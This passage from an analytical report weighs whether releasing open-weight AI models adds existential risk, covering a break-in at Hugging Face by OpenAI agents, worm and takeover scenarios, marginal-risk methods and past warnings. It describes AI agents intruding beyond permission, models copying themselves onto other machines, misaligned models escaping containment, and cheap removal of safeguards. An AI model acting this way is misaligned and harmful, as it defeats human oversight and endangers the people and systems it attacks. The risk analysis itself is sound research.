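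Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of days and did not send the stolen credentials outside the company.

This is a real benefit of open weights, but closed developers could provide much of it by giving trusted defenders versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the same defences could fend off millions of other attacks, but Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated, according to The Next Web.

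Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it, but OpenAI later identified the model as its own. If the agents had been running an open model on private computers, perhaps nobody could have identified it.

### Could a cyberattack be an existential catastrophe?

The best argument that it could starts with the prototype worm. Differences between countries' equipment and software would offer less protection against a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. A far more capable one might disrupt power, water, payments and hospitals around the world, and reinfect computers as fast as people repaired them. Billions of people depend on food and medicine that networked systems help to deliver. If those systems stayed down for months, more people could die than in any pandemic in history.

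It would still be very hard for this to cause extinction or permanent collapse. A worm runs on computers that need electricity, so if it shut down the power grid for long, it would stop running once the backup generators ran out of fuel. If people could not restore their systems by hand or from backups, they could live without computers, as everyone did a century ago, although the world could then support far fewer people.

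The worst worms so far have done nothing like this. In 2017, WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Companies and hospitals recovered from both. The limited damage from earlier worms is only weak evidence about what a much smarter, adaptive worm could do, but such a worm would depend on electricity just as much.

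An AI system could get around that problem only if it controlled enough of the physical world to keep its own power stations and data centres running. By then it would have taken over, and the cyberattack would have been one of the steps, which is probably the strongest reason to connect hacking with existential risk. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi similarly calls the cybersecurity threats from Mythos catastrophic and treats existential danger as an additional threat from the more advanced AI that Mythos points towards.

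On this view, the existential risk from a model's hacking ability depends on what else the model can do. GLM-5.3 can build an attack on a browser, and a much smaller open model can copy itself onto an undefended machine. Neither has been shown to survive for weeks while people try to remove it, or to run physical infrastructure. A test in which a model's copies had to find their own targets and outlast human defenders would measure the danger of losing control much better than another benchmark of security flaws.

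## Why do many researchers say that releasing current models adds little existential risk?

Researchers who think today's open models add little existential risk mostly rely on five arguments. They say that the models lack the abilities needed for a takeover, that each release adds little to what people can already do, that stronger closed models arrive first, that the largest models are expensive to run, and that a smaller disaster would make governments act before an existential one.

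The arguments about ability and expense apply mainly to today's models and weaken as models improve. The arguments about closed models and smaller disasters could also apply to later models, but only under conditions that may not last. Researchers can ask how much risk any release adds, and the answer can differ from one model to the next.

### Do language models lack what a takeover would need?

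Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Jacob Browning argued that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. They wanted machines to learn about the world by interacting with it rather than from people's descriptions of it. If they are right, a system trained only on text will not outwit humanity, whether or not its weights are public.

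Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes them and argues more broadly that training ever larger models had begun to bring smaller gains, and that models were poor at long-term planning, continual learning and dealing with the physical world. It also says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Brookings, a think tank that receives money from Meta, still called building superintelligence extremely risky until researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, but it thought there was plenty of time to make that progress.

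Later results have weakened the claim that progress had slowed. In July 2025, Brookings saw no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. But in Mozilla's 2026 analysis, the length of task closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months. Claude Mythos Preview has since finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for about 15 hours to break into a properly secured one. Systems that can do this can plan, at least in software, where they quickly find out whether a step has worked. These results provide much less evidence about whether models can keep learning from experience or cope with the physical world.

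LeCun and Browning's claim is harder to test because leading developers no longer train models on language alone. Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. In a chapter that Brookings cites, David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of learning by trial and error, recommend that AI systems learn from data they generate by interacting with their surroundings. Moonshot's method is at least a step in that direction. Even if LeCun and Browning are right about models trained only on text, their claim may offer little reassurance about the models that developers now build.

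Brookings also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence requires sentience and that nothing inside a language model could produce feelings. Even if she is right about intelligence, her argument has little to do with danger, because a program can break into a hospital's computers without feeling anything.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the main limits on AI's effects are how quickly institutions adopt it and physical obstacles that intelligence alone cannot remove. For example, a model may know how to run a power station, but it cannot do so without control of the equipment, and even then it needs people to deliver fuel and replace broken parts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which they wrote with other researchers, suggests that information may not be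 a major barrier to a biological attack, and that society might do more good by intervening at a later stage.

This version of the argument has held up better, and much of it would apply to a far more capable model. But attackers do not have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without its permission. Institutions may also remove the obstacles themselves by giving AI systems control of payments, factories or weapons, either to save money or because a rival has already done so.

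The direct evidence about today's open models is more convincing than any theory about language or institutions. Researchers have seen these models copy themselves only onto machines that were easy to break into, and have not shown that one could survive attempts to remove it. This is good reason to think that today's models cannot take over, but researchers will have to check again whenever a much stronger model comes out.

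### How much does one more release add?

Many defenders of open weights accept that a model could help someone do harm, but argue that the same person could do the harm anyway. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for testing this claim about any particular kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use a model.
2. Work out how much risk already exists without open models.
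3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the method on two cases, with opposite results. The first was using AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use similar tools to find the flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, so they judged the marginal risk low.

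The second case was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had been able to do this with Photoshop for decades, but open image models made it much easier for those without technical skills. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and some models could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk and that defending against it would be hard. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that promote or benefit from openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, but their method does not always produce findings that favour openness.

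Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each covering a different worry: phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of adults and sexual images of children. Six of the seven were incomplete. For example, one study showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. This does not establish marginal risk if the same information is freely available online. Kapoor and colleagues claimed only that the six studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. They think people disagree so much about open models partly because different studies cover different steps.

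Kapoor and colleagues did not study whether open models pose an existential risk, though people sometimes cite this work as showing that the risk is small. They exclude "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote and acknowledge that their method cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

It is also unclear how the second step would apply to a takeover. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This is possible for cyberattacks, which predate language models, but the paper notes that the method applies differently to loss of control, which has no such baseline because it requires AI. Researchers can still compare open release with closed release, and Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely.

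Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for finding software flaws also depended on three assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look weaker now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. The estimate dates from February 2024, so it is weak evidence about models released at the end of 2026.

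### Small additions can build up

Bengio and colleagues accept that asking about marginal risk is useful, but warn that a series of small increases can greatly raise the total. Suppose each release raises the risk of some disaster by 5% relative to its previous level. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), but a developer who compares the tenth model only with the ninth will report an increase of 5%.

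*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that fails to notice its water gradually heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases only against earlier open releases. Open weights make the problem worse because a developer that discovers it has gone too far can only stop publishing new models.

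The risk doesn't necessarily build up this way. If better defences cut it by 5% after each release, it would be about 2.5% lower after ten releases than at the start. Later models might also add no risk if an earlier one already gives attackers all the help they can use. The total could therefore be low, although the calculation shows that a developer can't infer this from ten low increases.

Whether a 63% increase matters depends on the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the chance of extinction from an engineered disease started at one in a million, the ten releases would raise it to 1.6 in a million. If it started at one in 1,000, they would raise it to 1.6 in 1,000, which is an enormous increase in expected deaths. People can therefore agree that each release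 raises the risk by 5% and still reach opposite conclusions about the releases because they disagree about the original risk.

The same paper raises the harder problem that competing companies can all behave recklessly while making the same excuse. If each company assumes that its rivals are about to release something equally dangerous, each can say that its own release adds almost nothing, and this might even be true for each company separately. Comparing every new model with the tools available on some fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals, would at least show how much the risk has grown. Wallace and colleagues recommended something similar when they said that developers should consider absolute risk too.

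The evidence also doesn't justify how confidently people assert that marginal risk is low. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes as unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues criticized studies claiming danger for skipping steps, and anyone who claims that a release is safe should have to complete the same steps.

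### Stronger closed models arrive first

Scott Alexander thinks the danger of a takeover by an open model is limited because closed models will reach the same capabilities first. On Astral Codex Ten, he writes that the best closed models have been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay ahead. If those models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people what a similar open model could do and help them prepare. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after the open model is released.

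Nathan Lambert, who is much keener on open models, also likes the delay. In his April 2026 essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he calls it a "total blessing" because it lets people watch what the strongest models do while still allowing useful open models to exist.

The value of a six-month delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need three months, they will be ready before the open model arrives. If they need two years, people will be exposed for 18 months. Reducing the delay to four months would make that 20 months, which is not much worse. But if defenders need six months, the same reduction would leave people exposed for two months instead of not at all.

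Fixing software may be close to that last case. Lambert asks how much of the most important software people could repair with months of private access to Mythos, and what they would never fix. Amodei expects defences against biological weapons to take years, so a small change in the lag matters less there. The calculation assumes that preparation begins at once. If a laboratory takes two months to notice that its model is dangerous and another month to tell anyone, only three of the six months remain for defenders to prepare.

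The lag may also shrink. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, making decisions about open release more urgent. In April, however, Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind, at least in general ability. Current estimates put the lag at four to six months, but they do not show whether it will grow or shrink. If closed laboratories agreed to slow down and open developers did not, the lag would shrink even if open developers progressed no faster than before.

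A more serious problem is that closed models may not be aligned. Alexander himself says, "Currently nobody knows how to align AI". How this affects his argument depends on what happens to the closed models.

If a misaligned closed model escapes and takes over, a later open release makes no difference because the catastrophe has already happened. This possibility makes AI as a whole more dangerous, but it is not an extra reason to fear open weights. If developers manage to align their models, Alexander's argument works reasonably well, at least where six months is long enough to prepare.

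Open release looks most dangerous in a situation between these two, where developers fail to align a model but can still contain it by watching what it does, limiting its access to other computers and switching it off when it misbehaves. They could not trust such a model to organise humanity's defence. Months later, someone could publish a model with similar abilities and faults, and thousands of people could run it without any of those precautions. The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that this situation is realistic, since OpenAI had trouble containing agents even inside its own test.

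Kokotajlo's view that a stronger closed system could protect people from a weaker open one depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*, someone wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", being a year behind would make open models irrelevant. The essay's writer asked for a survey or research paper supporting this. Someone from the *AI 2027* side replied that the claim followed from the speed of progress in their scenario, and that a survey would be worth little because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question.

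The same answer suggested that, in the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI systems would launch first strikes against terrorist groups and companies that seemed to be a real threat. Those strikes might stop a dangerous open model, but in that ending the leading systems go on to kill everyone. The answer therefore supports only the claim that open models would not be the main danger.

The argument could hold for later models if closed developers stay far enough ahead, align or at least control their systems, and tell people what they find. At present, it gives better reason to expect some warning than to expect that people will use the warning well.

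### The cost of running a very large model

Anyone can download a model's weights, but the largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer. In April, Lambert estimated that running an open model as large as Anthropic's Mythos would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos, so he guessed 8 trillion parameters, partly from its price. He warned readers not to treat his figures as "ground truth".

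Readers can check the estimate with simple arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, 8 trillion parameters need 8,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of 100 chips. Running the model would take some additional memory, but compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. At $10,000 a day for all 100 chips, each chip costs just over $4 an hour.

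Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so on the same assumptions it would need about 35 chips and cost $3,500 a day, or half as much if compressed. This is too expensive for most lone attackers, who would probably also struggle to set it up. Lambert argues that a model like Mythos would give the best attackers better tools but would not give every teenager with internet access a catastrophic weapon.

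However, attackers could rent the chips instead of buying them. Renting enough for Lambert's hypothetical model would cost about $20,000 for a weekend, or $1 million for 100 days. A government could easily afford this, many criminal groups could too, and Aum Shinrikyo probably could have.

Most people pay far less, because they use a company that runs the model for many customers at once. At its developer's prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 for a full attempt at AISI's 32-step attack. But criminals who use a host might be noticed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that specialise in hosting models know which models their customers are using, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. An attacker can avoid this by renting general-purpose computers and installing the model, but that costs much more, because the attacker has to pay for the chips even when they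 are idle.

As smaller models improve, the cost of running a model with any given level of ability also falls. One commenter on the *AI 2027* essay had run many experiments on Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models and found that versions with about 30 billion parameters were "strongly competitive" with closed models up to a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote better, but the small models were more likely to pass a high-school exam. A model of that size fits on a single H100 with memory left over. More recently, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 at copying an open model onto other machines.

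An attacker who needs only one of Mythos's skills may not need a model as large as Mythos. Lambert assumed that an open model with Mythos's abilities would be about that large, but the much smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has since built a browser attack for about $20, with some human help.

High costs do not protect against well-resourced attackers, who can share altered models with everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with nearly as much money and expertise as a model's developer. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user does not need to know how to remove them, but still needs enough chips to run the altered model. The team could reduce the number of chips needed by publishing a compressed version, or by using distillation to train a smaller model to copy the dangerous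 skills.

The argument from cost will probably always apply to the largest models, since developers keep making them bigger, but it will eventually stop applying to any given dangerous ability.

### Would a smaller disaster come first?

Alexander has another reason for leaving open models alone for now. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, and perhaps excessively, once one begins. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He therefore wants AI safety advocates to save their political influence for dangers that would give no useful warning.

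Alexander argues that criminals' use of open models to break into computers would give plenty of warning. If such attacks did billions of dollars of damage, he expects that people would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He similarly argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would "go into panic mode" as soon as they learned that AI had helped.

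He recognises the best objection to this, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attacks between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective.

In a rough calculation, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine more doublings, or three years if each takes four months. Terrorists or criminals carried out three prominent biological attacks in the past half-century, or 0.06 a year. If attacks happen at random and continue at that rate, the chance of having none in three years is e^(−0.06 × 3), or about 84%, so governments would probably get no warning.

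Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them ten times as frequent, the chance of getting no warning would fall to about 17%. His conclusion depends on this increase, which nobody has observed yet. The calculation leaves out minor incidents and plots that the police stop, which could also provide a warning. Alexander mentions a suspected biological laboratory in Las Vegas as an example of people caught before they had released anything. But any of these events would serve as a warning only if investigators found out that AI had helped, which may be difficult if the attacker ran an open model privately.

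He also thinks that hacking would get people's attention even without biological attacks. This is plausible, but a serious hacking incident might not lead to the right response. The Hugging Face break-in involved closed models, and Hugging Face used an open one to investigate it. People could reasonably conclude that open models are useful for defence, but governments would learn little from the incident about whether a later open model will help someone make a virus.

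Alexander does not address another difficulty, which is that a ban can stop new releases but cannot remove existing copies. The warning would therefore have to come before anyone published the truly dangerous model, not just before someone misused it. Suppose a developer publishes such a model in January, and the first small attack that uses it comes in June. A ban in July would make the model harder to find and might stop stronger ones, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it. If governments acted only after the release, they would have to rely on defences such as checking DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. The ban would also have to cover China, where developers publish most of the strongest open models.

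Alexander does not apply his argument to takeover by a superintelligent AI. He compares such an AI to the Japanese forces before Pearl Harbor, except that it would be clever enough not to miscalculate. It would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a small first attack before preparing would be foolish. Preparing might also take years of alignment research.

His argument is therefore mostly about misuse by people, and as much about political tactics as about risk. He admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks and deaths from anthrax sounds callous, but he accepts them because he thinks supporters of open weights would win a political fight now and governments will be much more willing to act later. Someone could agree with all of this and still think the next release is dangerous.

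## Were earlier warnings about open release wrong?

No catastrophe followed the warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, but very few of the people who gave them predicted one by a date that has now passed. Most of them either worried about lesser harms, some of which did arrive, or were talking about later models. Defenders of open weights often argue that people have raised the alarm before and nothing happened. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, for example, Lambert writes that the fears about both models "came and went".

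### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abuse on social media, and automate spam and phishing. The announcement does not mention mass death or give a date for these harms.

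GPT-2 was crude by today's standards. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and it wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on topics its training data covered well. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in the announcement.

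Many academic language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) because he felt nobody had yet made a thoughtful case for release, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, an early example of what *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls staged release. The idea is to study possible harms at each stage before publishing something stronger. When OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019, it reported three findings that bear on misuse:

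- People rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the size below that.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

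OpenAI became more willing to publish because the rating rose only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.91. This is an early case of a developer judging a release by its marginal risk. The ratings also show the weakness of that method, which leaves out earlier increases. The previous increase was more than three times as large.

The warning in OpenAI's announcement was wrong, or at least too cautious, about GPT-2 itself, but it was right about the technology. People now misuse language models in every way on OpenAI's list, and in more harmful ways. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft caught government-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could disrupt their work only because it ran the models.

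### Llama 2 and the 1918 flu

After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023, members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, mentions one possible harm of this kind, that LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, may have helped attackers steal people's work login details.

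A much graver warning came in October 2023 from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, who asked in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* whether publishing stronger models would help people start a pandemic. They gave 17 people in the Boston area one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one without its safeguards. Participants had to pose as bioterrorists, be open about their intentions, and try to find out how to get the 1918 influenza virus.

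That virus killed 50 to 100 million people, but most people today have some immunity to its descendants. The researchers chose it partly because of this immunity, and estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

The ordinary model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information, though one came very close. The researchers found that the altered model could guide someone through the easiest route in half an hour, but only if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

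The experiment had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it cannot show how much Llama 2 added. Gopal and colleagues accept that people could find the information elsewhere. They argue that a model lets people see much faster whether a plan is feasible, and that this affects what they attempt. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Earlier warnings that people could remove the safeguards from open models have held up well. Retraining Llama 2 to ignore its safeguards cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train the model from scratch. Two years later, people also removed the safeguards from OpenAI's gpt-oss, despite the company's unusually thorough testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the model's release.

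The larger claim is that later open models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses. Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where openness does more harm than good, but that "future models will." They didn't say when, or how capable a model would have to be, so nothing that has happened since could prove them wrong. In a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without it. This is some evidence against the claim for models as capable as those tested, but not for later models.

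### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

Lambert describes the danger people saw in GPT-4 as more hypothetical, especially in biology, but he does not name anyone who predicted that an open model that strong would cause a disaster. OpenAI's study had concluded that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping people create biological threats. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of a model that matched GPT-4, and no known catastrophe resulted. Anyone who expected a model at that level to cause one was wrong, or at least early.

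Amodei gave one of the few warnings with a date. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He was referring to AI in general, and he did not predict whether people would carry out such attacks.

The three years in his warning ended in July 2026. By then, several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices. This falls short of what he feared, but no test has shown he was wrong.

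The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. But in a March 2024 submission to the US government, MIRI (2024) wrote that the systems of the time were probably not powerful enough to cause the catastrophes it worried about. It also counted their usefulness to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open.

MIRI also forecast that open models similar to the closed models of March 2024 might be available by early 2026. It based this on the open model Mixtral 8x7B, which had roughly matched GPT-3.5 after 21 months, suggesting a lag of about two years. Meta matched GPT-4 with an open model only four months after MIRI wrote this, so the best-known pessimists had expected open models to improve much more slowly than they did.

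MIRI's response was one of 332 comments submitted to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open models or to rule them out in the future. It recommended leaving developers free to publish while the government monitored the risks, partly by tracking the capabilities of closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years.

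NTIA wrote that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It did not conclude from this that open models are safe. It said that its evidence offered little insight into future releases, and warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The loudest alarm was about money and American leadership, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Amodei said in an interview the next month that a DeepSeek model had no effective safeguards and had therefore done worse than practically any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out rare information about biological weapons. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, but he thought later ones might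 be soon.

### Which forecasts failed?

The table also includes a more recent episode. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, reported fears that open models could reach a similar level within six months.

| Model and year | Who warned, and of what | By when | What happened |
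|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI: fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam | No date | Little known misuse of GPT-2, much more of later models |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law: fraud, malware, harassment | No date | Probably some misuse |
| Successors to Llama 2, 2023 | Gopal and colleagues: wide access to pandemic viruses | No date | Not yet tested |
| AI in general, 2023 | Amodei: many more people able to carry out biological attacks | July 2026 | Neither shown nor ruled out |
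| Open models like GPT-4, 2024 | MIRI: expected them, but no catastrophe | Early 2026 | Arrived in July 2024 |
| Open models in general, 2024 | NTIA: too little evidence to decide | No date | Developers kept publishing stronger models |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Amodei: later models may give dangerous help with biology | "Before long" | Neither shown nor ruled out |
| Open models like Mythos, 2026 | Critics cited by CMS: a match within six months | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 matched it at browser attacks, but not at attacking whole networks |

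MIRI's forecast is the only one here that clearly missed its date, because MIRI underestimated open models. Some reassuring forecasts have also done badly. In the essay where he dismissed earlier fears, Lambert wrote that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do, but GLM-5.3 took about four months to match Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. He had also said that open models would probably stay closer in narrow skills such as coding.

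The clearest harm from an open release came from image models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the online launch. People have since used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Lambert, who thinks the alarm about language models is misguided, accepts that open image models crossed a red line long ago.

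This harm arrived quickly because it takes little skill and many people want to cause it. If a model makes it easier, victims will notice within months. Biological attacks are so rare that, even if a model made one much more likely, years might pass before anyone tried.

The record on disinformation is more encouraging. Lambert recalls that many people expected false or misleading text to make open models unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thinks they misjudged what was holding propagandists back. Reaching people and being believed is harder than writing the text. The same mistake is possible in biology, where a model may supply plenty of information to people who mainly lack laboratory skill. A warning deserves more weight when it includes evidence that the model supplies what would-be attackers lack.

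### What seven quiet years can show

About seven years have passed since OpenAI published the full GPT-2, and no open language model is known to have caused a catastrophe. But if the chance of a catastrophe had been 2% every year, the chance of seven years without one would still be 0.98^7, or about 87%. The record so far is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

A record without a catastrophe does count against more extreme views. Suppose a person initially thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Seven years without a catastrophe have a probability of 21% if the higher figure is right and 99% if the lower one is, so this person should then give the higher figure a probability of only about 17%. If the higher figure had been 2% instead, its probability would have fallen only from 50% to 47%.

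The absence of a catastrophe so far is strong evidence against the view that one was likely every year, but almost no evidence against a yearly risk of a few per cent. A 2% yearly risk would still be terrible, since it would make a catastrophe more likely than not within 35 years.

These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same, although the models have improved enormously. Suppose instead that the risk was 0.05% in the first year and doubled every year, reaching 3.2% in the seventh. These numbers are invented, and no risk can double forever. Under these assumptions, seven years without a catastrophe would have been about 94% likely, but the chance of one in the following three years would be about 39%. Seven years without a catastrophe are therefore more likely if the risk started tiny and is growing fast than if it was 2% all along.

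Most of the seven years may count for little, because the models were too weak to be a fair test. If only open models at the level of Kimi K3 are capable enough to matter, the record covers less than five months. Even if the risk were 2% a year, five months without a catastrophe would be more than 99% likely. But people can misuse this argument by deciding after every year without a catastrophe that the models were still too weak. The argument is fair only if the people making it say in advance which ability would make a model dangerous, and Gopal and colleagues did not.

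OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights, so the fear that GPT-4 would be dangerous in everyone's hands in 2023 was never tested. Open models took another 16 months to catch up with it, and by then society had had some time to adjust.

There may also be few reports of harm partly because people haven't looked for it. Özcan and colleagues point out that weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open models without presenting comparable safety tests. A secret attempt that failed would be even harder to find. But a successful attack that killed thousands of people would have made the news, even if nobody learned that an open model had helped.

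Humanity's survival is also hard to interpret as evidence about extinction risk, because anyone able to check the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive.

Repeated false alarms can still be a good reason to put less trust in the people who raised them. But these alarms are less independent than they look. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, gave the 2023 testimony, criticised DeepSeek in 2025 and runs the company that withheld Mythos Preview. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* calls the decision to withhold it the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public.

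In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the public was fooled twice by the same kind of warning, from OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026, because Anthropic soon added guardrails and put its model on sale. That may be a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but guardrails offer little protection once a model's weights are public. The evidence behind the two warnings was also very different. OpenAI had some fluent text and a list of possible misuses, while Anthropic, according to The Decoder, could point to thousands of security flaws that its model had found in operating systems and browsers.

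## Do developers get used to new capabilities and misjudge them?

Developers often misjudge what AI models do for them. In the best-known experiment, they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The worry about open models is that developers will underrate them instead. After years of rapid progress, and of warnings like the one about GPT-2, they may be so used to new abilities that a dangerous model no longer alarms them. Psychologists call the general process hedonic adaptation, in which people's satisfaction returns towards its earlier level after a change for better or worse. The effect is real but weaker than commonly believed, and the evidence that it distorts anyone's view of open models is indirect.

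### What hedonic adaptation is

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the "hedonic treadmill" in 1971. They thought that people react only briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, much as someone wearing perfume soon stops noticing the smell. In their view, someone who keeps chasing the next success is on a treadmill because the effort never makes them any happier.

Brickman and two colleagues tested the idea in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The difference between the winners and the comparison group could easily be due to chance.

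The accident victims in this study were less happy than the comparison group, although people often cite it as showing that victims end up about as happy as anyone else. In 2006, Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated from its data, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, that the difference was about 0.75 standard deviations. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than about 77% of the comparison group. The study also did not follow people over time, so it could not show that anyone's happiness had changed and then recovered. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* notes that most evidence for adaptation has this weakness.

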